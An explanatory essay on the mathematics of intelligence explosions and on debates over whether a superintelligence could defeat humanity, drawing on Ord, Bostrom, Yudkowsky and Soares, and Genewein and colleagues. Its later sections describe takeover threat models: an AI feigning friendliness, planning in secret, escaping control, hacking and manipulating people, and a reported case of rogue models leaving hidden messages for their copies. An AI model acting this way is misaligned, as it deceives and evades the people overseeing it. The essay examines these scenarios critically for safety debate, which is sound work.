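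### The growth equation

Chalmers counts generations and has little to say about how long each one takes. To get "soon after", he adds the assumption that the machines will run on much faster hardware than ours. Most mathematical models put time in explicitly, through the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here, A is present ability, k is a constant and r is the growth exponent. If r is 0, ability has no effect on progress and A rises in a straight line. If r is negative, progress slows as ability rises.

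In this equation, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is ½, that is about 1.4 times as long, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. These times add up to a finite total, so ability doubles infinitely many times before a fixed date.

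Here are three such curves, all of which start at an ability of 1 and grow at first by 10% a year.

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After five years the curves are still close together, and with noisy measurements it would be hard to tell which one the world was following, but after nine years it would be obvious.

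If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)·k·A₀^(r−1)) years, where A₀ is the starting ability. With the numbers in the table, that takes 10 years if r is 2, 100 years if r is 1.1 and 1,000 years if r is 1.01. An exponent above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee dramatic change within a lifetime, even though the curve eventually reaches infinity.

Economists call r an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that if a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by more than 1%, AI progress accelerates even if human labour and computing power don't grow. If it speeds up progress by less than 1%, growth dies out. They stress that the elasticity can change as A rises, so an acceleration today need not last. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for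 capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than the usual one of rapidly increasing ability.

### Where the exponent comes from

Anyone can write down a power r, but it takes a theory to say what its value should be. Several recent models start from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is

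dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In Jones's theory, λ can be lower than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate, an effect known as "stepping on toes". If λ is ½, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.

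The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers stays the same. According to Jones, technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because better technology allowed the population, and therefore the number of researchers, to grow.

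AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. If AI systems do the research, the size of the workforce depends on how much computing power they have, C, and on how efficiently their software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A now stands for that efficiency, then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

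dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, so does δC^λ, and the model reduces to the simple growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. In that case, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Suppose efficiency doubles, which doubles the number of researchers. Because ideas are now harder to find, keeping the same percentage growth would require 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers. If λ is greater than β, doubling them is more than enough and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller, doubling them is not enough and growth slows down.

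Some papers, such as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), instead use r for the ratio λ/β. This ratio crosses 1 at the same point as the exponent 1 + λ − β, so both definitions give the same condition for explosive growth, but away from that point their values can differ a lot. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is only 1.3. Anyone comparing published values of r, which rest on uncertain measurements, has to check which definition each paper uses.

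The substitution L = CA also assumes that AI does all the research and that research needs only labour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits shortages of computing power and data.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation uses a power of A. If you replace A^r with A·log(A), successive doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a unit of time, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time. Ability grows as the exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date.

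Ord gives a general test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Add up these times from the starting ability all the way to infinity, and if the total is finite, the curve has a singularity. (He also requires f(A) to stay positive, since otherwise growth would stop on the way.)

The A·log(A) case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of colleagues it has. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 discussion because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the case requires precise conditions, and a little duplicated effort ("stepping on toes") or depletion of the easier ideas ("fishing out") would slow growth below this rate.

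Ord's more important objection is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in steps. He compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from the speaker it feeds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. The time for one trip around the loop is called the generation time, and in AI research it can be months or years.

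Call the nth generation time T_n and the gain in ability during that generation ΔA_n. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. If the gains add up to a finite number, ability stays within a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

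Neither condition can compensate for the other. Ord imagines a loop in which each generation multiplies A by 2^A, which is extremely fast improvement, while the generation time shrinks as 1/n. That process never reaches infinity, because 1/n shrinks too slowly. In his other example, the nth generation adds only 1/n to ability, so the gains keep getting smaller, but the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough for the process to reach infinity. A singularity in such a model depends much more on how quickly the loop shortens than on how much each loop achieves.

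Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous model with a delay. If an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay, however short, ability never becomes infinite, whatever the values of λ and β. Growth can still be enormous. With a three-month delay and their illustrative numbers, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof applies only if every improvement reaches the workforce after the delay, so it does not cover a system that also has some instant feedback.

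Ord therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default, and singular growth as a special case. Suppose some good measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the simple equation, that pattern would mean ability was going to become infinite by some finite date. But if growth rates kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. No stretch of data can show which kind of growth is happening without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process.

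### Solomonoff's example with a floor

The simplest model of an explosion comes from Solomonoff, and Ord gives a simplified version of it. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes 24 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of research in 12 months. The doubling after that takes 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. The total is

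24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 48 months

After four years, the model gives infinitely fast computers.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the researchers think, because someone still has to make the new chips and install them. A month is a generously short estimate.

| Doubling | Months without a floor | Months with a floor | Total months with a floor | Speed compared with the start |
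|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 12 | 12 | 36 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 | 6 | 42 | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 | 3 | 45 | 16 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 times |
| 6th | 0.75 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 times |
| 7th | 0.375 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 times |

The floor makes no difference for the first 46.5 months, when the computers reach 32 times their starting speed. After that, their speed doubles every month. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, they are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year after the floor takes effect, they are about 131,000 times as fast. Growth this fast is still exponential, so the speed never becomes infinite.

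Ord expects every real loop to have some minimum generation time. He says it takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to develop a better way of training models, and seconds to produce a better "scaffold", the software around a model that lets it act. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at first, speed up as machines take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops shrinking, and finally level off.

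Chalmers calls the process in this example a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. He then combines the two. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. He adds that the laws of physics rule this out. If a generation can't take less than a month, the machines are 32 times as fast but only 1.6 times as intelligent when that limit takes effect.

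The model can reach infinity in a finite time even if each doubling doesn't take half as long as the one before. Moravec later found that it is enough for the nth generation to work n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes 24 months, infinitely many generations would then take less than 40 months in total. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

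Solomonoff's own equations were more elaborate. Once the combined workforce of humans and machines is large, its growth is proportional to the square of its size, which is the r = 2 case. The workforce then becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending on computers. Cutting the spending to a hundredth only postpones that date from 4.6 years away to 21.5. Solomonoff was right to distrust the infinity, because a tiny budget can't buy infinite research.

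### What becomes infinite

Growth models that reach infinity at a finite date predate the current debate about AI. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola, the curve that r = 2 produces, to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who cite this example, note that the world population was still finite a month before that date.

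Li and colleagues take their growth equation from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Li and colleagues, this working paper also treats the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

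The date of the infinity is also uncertain if improvements arrive at random. Li and colleagues model this with numbers that would put infinity 16.65 months away if progress were smooth. If each improvement raises ability by 1%, nine out of ten simulated explosions happen between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles ability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

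Even if a quantity did become infinite, what that meant would depend on how people had chosen to measure ability. Ord's example is reliability. Suppose engineers measure an AI system by how long it works, on average, before it makes a mistake. This number rises as mistakes become rarer, and it is infinite for a system that never makes one. If the engineers instead measure the percentage of answers the system gets right, the score rises from 99% to 99.9% and stops at 100%. The infinite time and the 100% score both mean that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

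Physicists have faced this situation with black holes. The original equations had an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates a model's "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress. It is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. Ord points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of computer task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they were. Such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the collection doesn't test.

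Whether growth counts as explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential if you measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers recognised that if his own argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves room for dispute.

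Whether a curve reaches infinity depends less on the scale. A curve that reaches infinity still does so on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. It can't reach infinity on a scale with a maximum, such as the score that Legg and Hutter proposed for intelligence.

The equation with 1 + λ − β describes only what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, so the quantity that becomes infinite is the AI labour that a fixed set of chips can supply. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but he says the equation does not model the intelligence explosion itself. Even unlimited computing power might not produce all-round ability. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests that performance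 may level off on problems where it cannot.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the same worry with human researchers. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but few people who have worked in research would believe this.

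Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output only about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

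Cunningham and colleagues add that the abilities that speed up AI research may be narrow. Systems could improve rapidly at optimising AI software without improving much at the broader work that affects the economy. An explosion on one measure could then have little effect outside the laboratory.

### Where growth would stop

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and say that in finite natural systems, friction typically slows growth long before the singularity and gives an S-shaped curve. The standard way to write such a curve for exponential growth is

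dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the second term nearly cancels the first and growth slows toward zero. Ord adds a similar limiting term to faster kinds of growth.

Adding a ceiling removes the infinity, but the explosion can still be large. On the r = 2 curve in the first table, ability passes a million times its starting level about five minutes before it becomes infinite. If the ceiling were that high, the model without a ceiling would be wrong only about the last moments of the climb. How far AI would end up above human ability therefore depends mostly on the height of the ceiling, which the growth equation doesn't give.

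Ord lists several possible upper limits on intelligence. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if it started from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Below that are limits on resources. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. If intelligence keeps rising with the energy and matter available, the most intelligent system possible in our solar system would be far less intelligent than the most intelligent system possible anywhere.

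Other ceilings depend on the technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm running on the same chips. The available training data may also lack the knowledge that certain skills require, especially knowledge nobody has put into words. Growth could stop before reaching any of these ceilings if the first system in the chain has a flaw that its successors inherit and can't fix.

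Ord observes that people who discuss recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume it would stop only at the highest of these ceilings, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. The idea of an all-knowing machine plausibly comes from this, but none of the equations supports it. Two explosions that began with different technologies could end at quite different levels of intelligence.

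## The view that superintelligence could overpower any human opposition

An intelligence explosion that levelled off could still leave machines far above the human level. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk think that such a machine could defeat all of humanity, even if people united against it. Yudkowsky has argued this for about two decades, and Bostrom described how it might happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter on how a conflict would go is titled "We'd Lose". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

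### Dominance without omnipotence

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the machine would be all-powerful. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they write that "Greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power". They accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but deny that these will happen to stop AI near the human level. *Resources for Chapter 6*, also on the website, lists the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics among the questions the book itself addresses.

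Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has used bolder language, speaking in interviews of "something approaching absolute power", according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. But he also co-wrote the DeepMind report that rejects omnipotence outright. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to take control of everything on the planet, including people. Control of one planet is far less than omnipotence, but it is still a very large claim, and the physical means need as much support as the cognitive ones.

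### Room above the human level

The headroom argument starts from the gradual evolution of human intelligence. On evolution's timescale, people began to build civilisations almost as soon as they were able to. The first species intelligent enough to do this is likely to be only just intelligent enough. Bostrom concludes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth).

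Biology also limits human brains. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A data centre has none of these limits. In a forum debate, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one participant accepts that returns to intelligence must diminish eventually but expects this to happen far above human level, because silicon isn't bound by biology's limits.

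These points make it likely that better minds than ours are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how much better those minds could be. A species can have little more than the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation whether the maximum possible is near or far. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence in human evolution. He argues that if each gain in intelligence had been far harder to get than the last, evolution should have slowed down sharply, but going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only intelligence up to the human level.

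Other animals provide some evidence on the opposite side. The essay *Limits to Learning* observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses are only distantly related, yet all seem to have stopped at similar levels of intelligence. Machines needn't stop there if the animals stopped because large brains need too much food, but they might face a similar limit if the reason is that one individual can learn only so much from its own experience.

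Headroom could also exist but hardly matter. Yudkowsky describes such a world, though he doesn't think we live in it. Most interesting problems there need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, and scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Engineers manage to build an artificial John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and ordinary scientists are cheaper.

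### Humans and chimpanzees

This view depends on intelligence bringing power, and the main evidence that it does is our own species. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years while chimpanzees have won none, and that something about our brains put the fate of the planet in our hands rather than theirs. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. Some people asked where an AI would get money or how it would stand up to guns, and he replied that the first humans started with neither.

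One common objection is that charismatic politicians run the world, not nerds. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they reply in *Isn't intelligence overrated?* that charisma comes from the brain too, and that by intelligence they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on machines having that full range of abilities. A system that was brilliant at chemistry and hopeless with people would be a much weaker opponent. However, they don't require a machine to beat humans at everything. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they say that if your sister is better than you at two thousand things and you are better at one, it is silly to insist that you are equals.

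*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes a review of the book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues against inferring power from intelligence. Bostrom attributes human power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if the comparison is more like an elephant and a mouse. Elephants don't rule over mice, although an elephant's brain weighs about ten thousand times as much as a mouse's.

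The timing of human success also fits the analogy poorly. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with stone tools. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and the first factories opened less than 300 years ago. Our brains didn't change much in that period, but people accumulated knowledge, and a growing population added to it.

*Limits to Learning* criticizes AI researchers for neglecting this research, and says the best account of it is Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, after eating a plant that they, unlike Aboriginal people, didn't know how to prepare safely. Although nothing was wrong with their brains, they lacked knowledge that other people had built up over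 many generations, and they couldn't work it out for themselves in time.

Numbers also matter in modern societies. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. The invention brought him no power, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

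Individual brains must still explain part of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans, but their cultures have produced nothing comparable. Bostrom points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who belong to no large civilisation but still achieve far more than apes. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion adds that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

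Bostrom's own argument also includes culture. According to a summary in the same discussion, slightly better mental faculties allowed our ancestors to pass on culture better, which suggests that substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. The summary's writer then asks why general intelligence should get the credit, since the key change may have been something narrower, such as better ways to store and communicate information. If so, Bostrom's inference about intelligence is weaker than it looks. But this is not very reassuring, because computers are extremely good at both.

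Language models also start with much of human culture, because they learn from a large part of what people have written, and they can pass on what they learn. A forum commenter who posts as "random developer" says that in the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, rogue language models set up secret message boards and left information there for other copies of themselves. The commenter compares this to the spread of memes.

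That shows AI systems sharing knowledge, but the harder part of culture is finding out over many years which knowledge is reliable. People learned to prepare poisonous plants because earlier people had fallen ill, and a message board does not speed up that kind of test.

The species analogy supports a weaker conclusion than its users want: one increase in intelligence, together with culture and numbers, eventually gave one species enormous power over the others. Some defenders include these extra conditions. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* attributes human dominance to greater intelligence and better coordination, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which draws on historical analogies, describes a "significantly smarter and better organized agent". Even then, chimpanzees never owned the power stations, laboratories and weapons that humans needed to win, whereas a superintelligence's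 opponents would own all of these at the start and would have had the chance to study it before letting it out.

### More time, more copies, better ideas

Each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence would bring a different advantage over human opponents. Speed would give the machine more time to think. According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A mind built from them might have a much smaller speed advantage, since it could need many more steps for each thought. Yudkowsky and Soares use a figure of at least 10,000 times human speed, which they repeat in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. If governments took a week to agree on a response, it could do about 190 years' worth of planning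 in that time.

But a three-day wait for a parcel would last 82 years in the machine's own time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would need to run physical tests and experiments, but doubt this would hinder it much.

A collective superintelligence would have the advantage of numbers, because new copies of software can be ready as soon as there are chips to run them on. A government that wants a thousand more engineers has to train them for years, and they will disagree with one another. *Superintelligence 5* adds that copies can have closely aligned goals because they are copies, and that some kinds of AI could share memories directly.

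Experience with human researchers suggests that adding more of them can produce less progress than expected. A commenter on the same guide says he used four lists of significant advances to measure scientific output and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't absorb most of what other scientists produce. Other commenters think earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. Which explanation is right matters a lot for AI, because copies that share memories might largely avoid the organisational problem but would have no more easy discoveries left to make than we do.

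A quality superintelligence would have an advantage because it could have ideas that its opponents could not. We know least about this form of superintelligence, because our only evidence comes from comparing species, or from comparing people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

Bostrom argues that the forms matter less in the long run because each could produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one. In his terms, a system's direct reach is what it can already do, and its indirect reach is what it could do after building the abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 6* (2020), a blog digest of his sixth chapter, quotes him as saying that for a system able to learn, "all other intellectual abilities" are within its indirect reach. This claim covers only intellectual abilities, so a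 machine could make itself skilled at logistics and still lack the vehicles to move anything.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom then names six "superpowers", the abilities he thinks would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises them.

| Superpower | What the machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
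| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and getting people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

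An ability counts as a superpower in this sense only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That standard rises as everyone else gets better tools. A machine that could out-hack every security team of 2014 might not meet it in a world where those teams have AI systems of their own.

A machine might not need all six abilities from the start. Intelligence amplification is the most obvious starting point, because a machine that is very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argues that other abilities would also work as starting points. With enough social manipulation, a machine could get human researchers to improve it. With hacking or economic productivity, it could get enough money to hire them, and technology research would also bring in money.

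At several points in these chains, however, the machine depends on people's cooperation, which they might withdraw. In another exchange, participants discuss an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers much of the world's wealth. One fears that its owners could use the money to fund research into more powerful AI. Another thinks the world would sooner close the stock markets for good than let a single trader dominate them. Shares are worth something only while other people honour them. A stolen server or a working weapon depends less on consent, so a machine with those would be harder to stop.

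Bostrom's example of a takeover begins with researchers who build a "seed AI", an early system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It acts openly only after that, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that they can't resist. In this scenario the AI wins largely by avoiding a fight until it is ready, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone notices what it is doing while they can still switch it off.

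He also argues that a fairly modest set of abilities would be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, and that humanity's own intelligence would be sufficient. The resources there could support at least 10^85 computational operations, or the equivalent of 10^58 human lives run as software. But his claim about abilities applies to a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival and free of opponents. It therefore covers what the winner of a conflict could do afterwards and leaves open who would win.

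### Moves that nobody can list

Readers can respond to any detailed takeover story by looking for a step they could block. In one that Yudkowsky offered in 2013, an AI quickly improves itself with extra hardware it buys or steals. It then learns to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which promised results within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and the factories to build much faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 and molecular factories didn't follow, but AlphaFold wasn't designed to build them, and designing a new molecular machine is harder than predicting the shape of an existing protein.

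Laboratories could block this route by screening their orders, but Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a capable agent would then look for another. He contrasts such an agent with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists controlled with cadmium-covered rods. The uranium did not try to push the rods back out, whereas an AI with a goal would try to get around any obstacle.

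The defenders also can't make a complete list of routes to block. Someone in 1850 who tried to list every way of destroying a city would have left out nuclear fission, because nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky includes making better plans than humans could imagine in his list of possible AI abilities, although he doesn't think the danger depends on such abilities.

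Even human skill can look impossible to other people. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. The essay grants that no mind can override the laws of physics, but argues that most of us are poor judges of what those laws allow.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat living things as examples of molecular-scale engineering, and so as a guide to what more advanced technology could do. Some bacteria copy themselves in about twenty minutes from simple nutrients, so a machine that does this is possible. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how long it would take to invent an artificial one.

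The argument from unlisted options is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have closed off every route, but a weaker reason to believe that an open route exists. Inventors spent centuries looking for a perpetual motion machine, and no amount of cleverness would have helped them, because such a machine is impossible. Undiscovered weapons and methods of persuasion almost certainly exist, but it is much harder to say whether a machine could find and use one before people stopped it. A review of the book in Lawfare describes whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity as an open question that Yudkowsky and Soares may be unable to settle.

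## The view that superintelligence would be vast but bounded

How much a superintelligence could do before people stopped it depends partly on what other limits it faces. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are limits but don't expect them to save us. Some developers of the most advanced AI systems also expect machines to go far beyond human ability, but they think the limits will affect the outcome much more. The developers' arguments are mostly about science and medicine, so they apply only indirectly to conflict.

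### Six limits and a caveat

Genewein and colleagues back up their statement that "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) with six kinds of limit:

- Physics: no signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- Real time: an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately enough has to run at the world's own pace.
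- Physical manipulation: building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build.
- Ignorance: knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control.
- Complexity: some problems need impractical amounts of computing to solve exactly.
- Logic: no program can answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given program will ever stop.

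Some limits would constrain a superintelligence much sooner than others. A signal at the speed of light can reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so that limit would hardly slow a superintelligence on this planet. But if a cell culture needs a week to grow, even a brilliant biologist has to wait a week for it.

The six limits also don't settle whether any particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this, giving as examples "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

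Chess shows why hard limits predict so little. Perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, so a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. This makes no practical difference, because chess programs that use rules of thumb and a partial search already beat every human. To show that a task is out of reach, theorists would have to prove that it has no good approximate solution either, and they know far less about which tasks lack one.

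Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to find out how well AI can do is to try it. They compare this to compressing a file. Exact reproduction requires a program of some minimum length. Shorter programs can reproduce the file only roughly, and in general nobody can predict how closely without running them. They therefore expect to learn what AI can do mostly by measuring it, with some help from theory. Current knowledge doesn't justify either promising that a superintelligence will cure ageing or ruling it out.

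### The best possible learner

Limits on learning can be stated more exactly for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate. As in Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, each world starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. If K is 10, the weight is about one in a thousand, and if K is 20, it is about one in a million.

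After each observation, AIXI updates these weights by the ordinary rules of probability. Worlds that predicted the observation gain weight relative to the others, and worlds that ruled it out disappear. AIXI then scores every possible plan:

expected reward = Σ (current weight of world μ) × (reward the plan would earn in μ)

The agent takes the first step of the highest-scoring plan, looks at the result and starts again. Someone still has to decide how much it should value a reward today against one next year, because that trade-off has no single correct answer.

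The prediction part of AIXI, called Solomonoff induction, learns extremely fast. Suppose it guesses a series of yes-or-no observations in a world without randomness, always picking the answer predicted by the worlds with more total weight. Each wrong guess rules out worlds holding at least half of the remaining weight, so the total at least halves. The true world is never ruled out, so the total can't fall below that world's starting weight of 2^(−K), which limits the learner to at most about K wrong guesses. In a world that takes K = 1,000 bits to describe, it will guess wrong at most about a thousand times, however long it runs. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds.

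AIXI has to observe the world to avoid those mistakes, because thinking harder won't help. Suppose that a hundred facts are as arbitrary as coin tosses. Without observations, AIXI would give about equal weight to both answers for each fact and get about half of them wrong, as would anyone else. It explores when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and it stops once it is certain enough.

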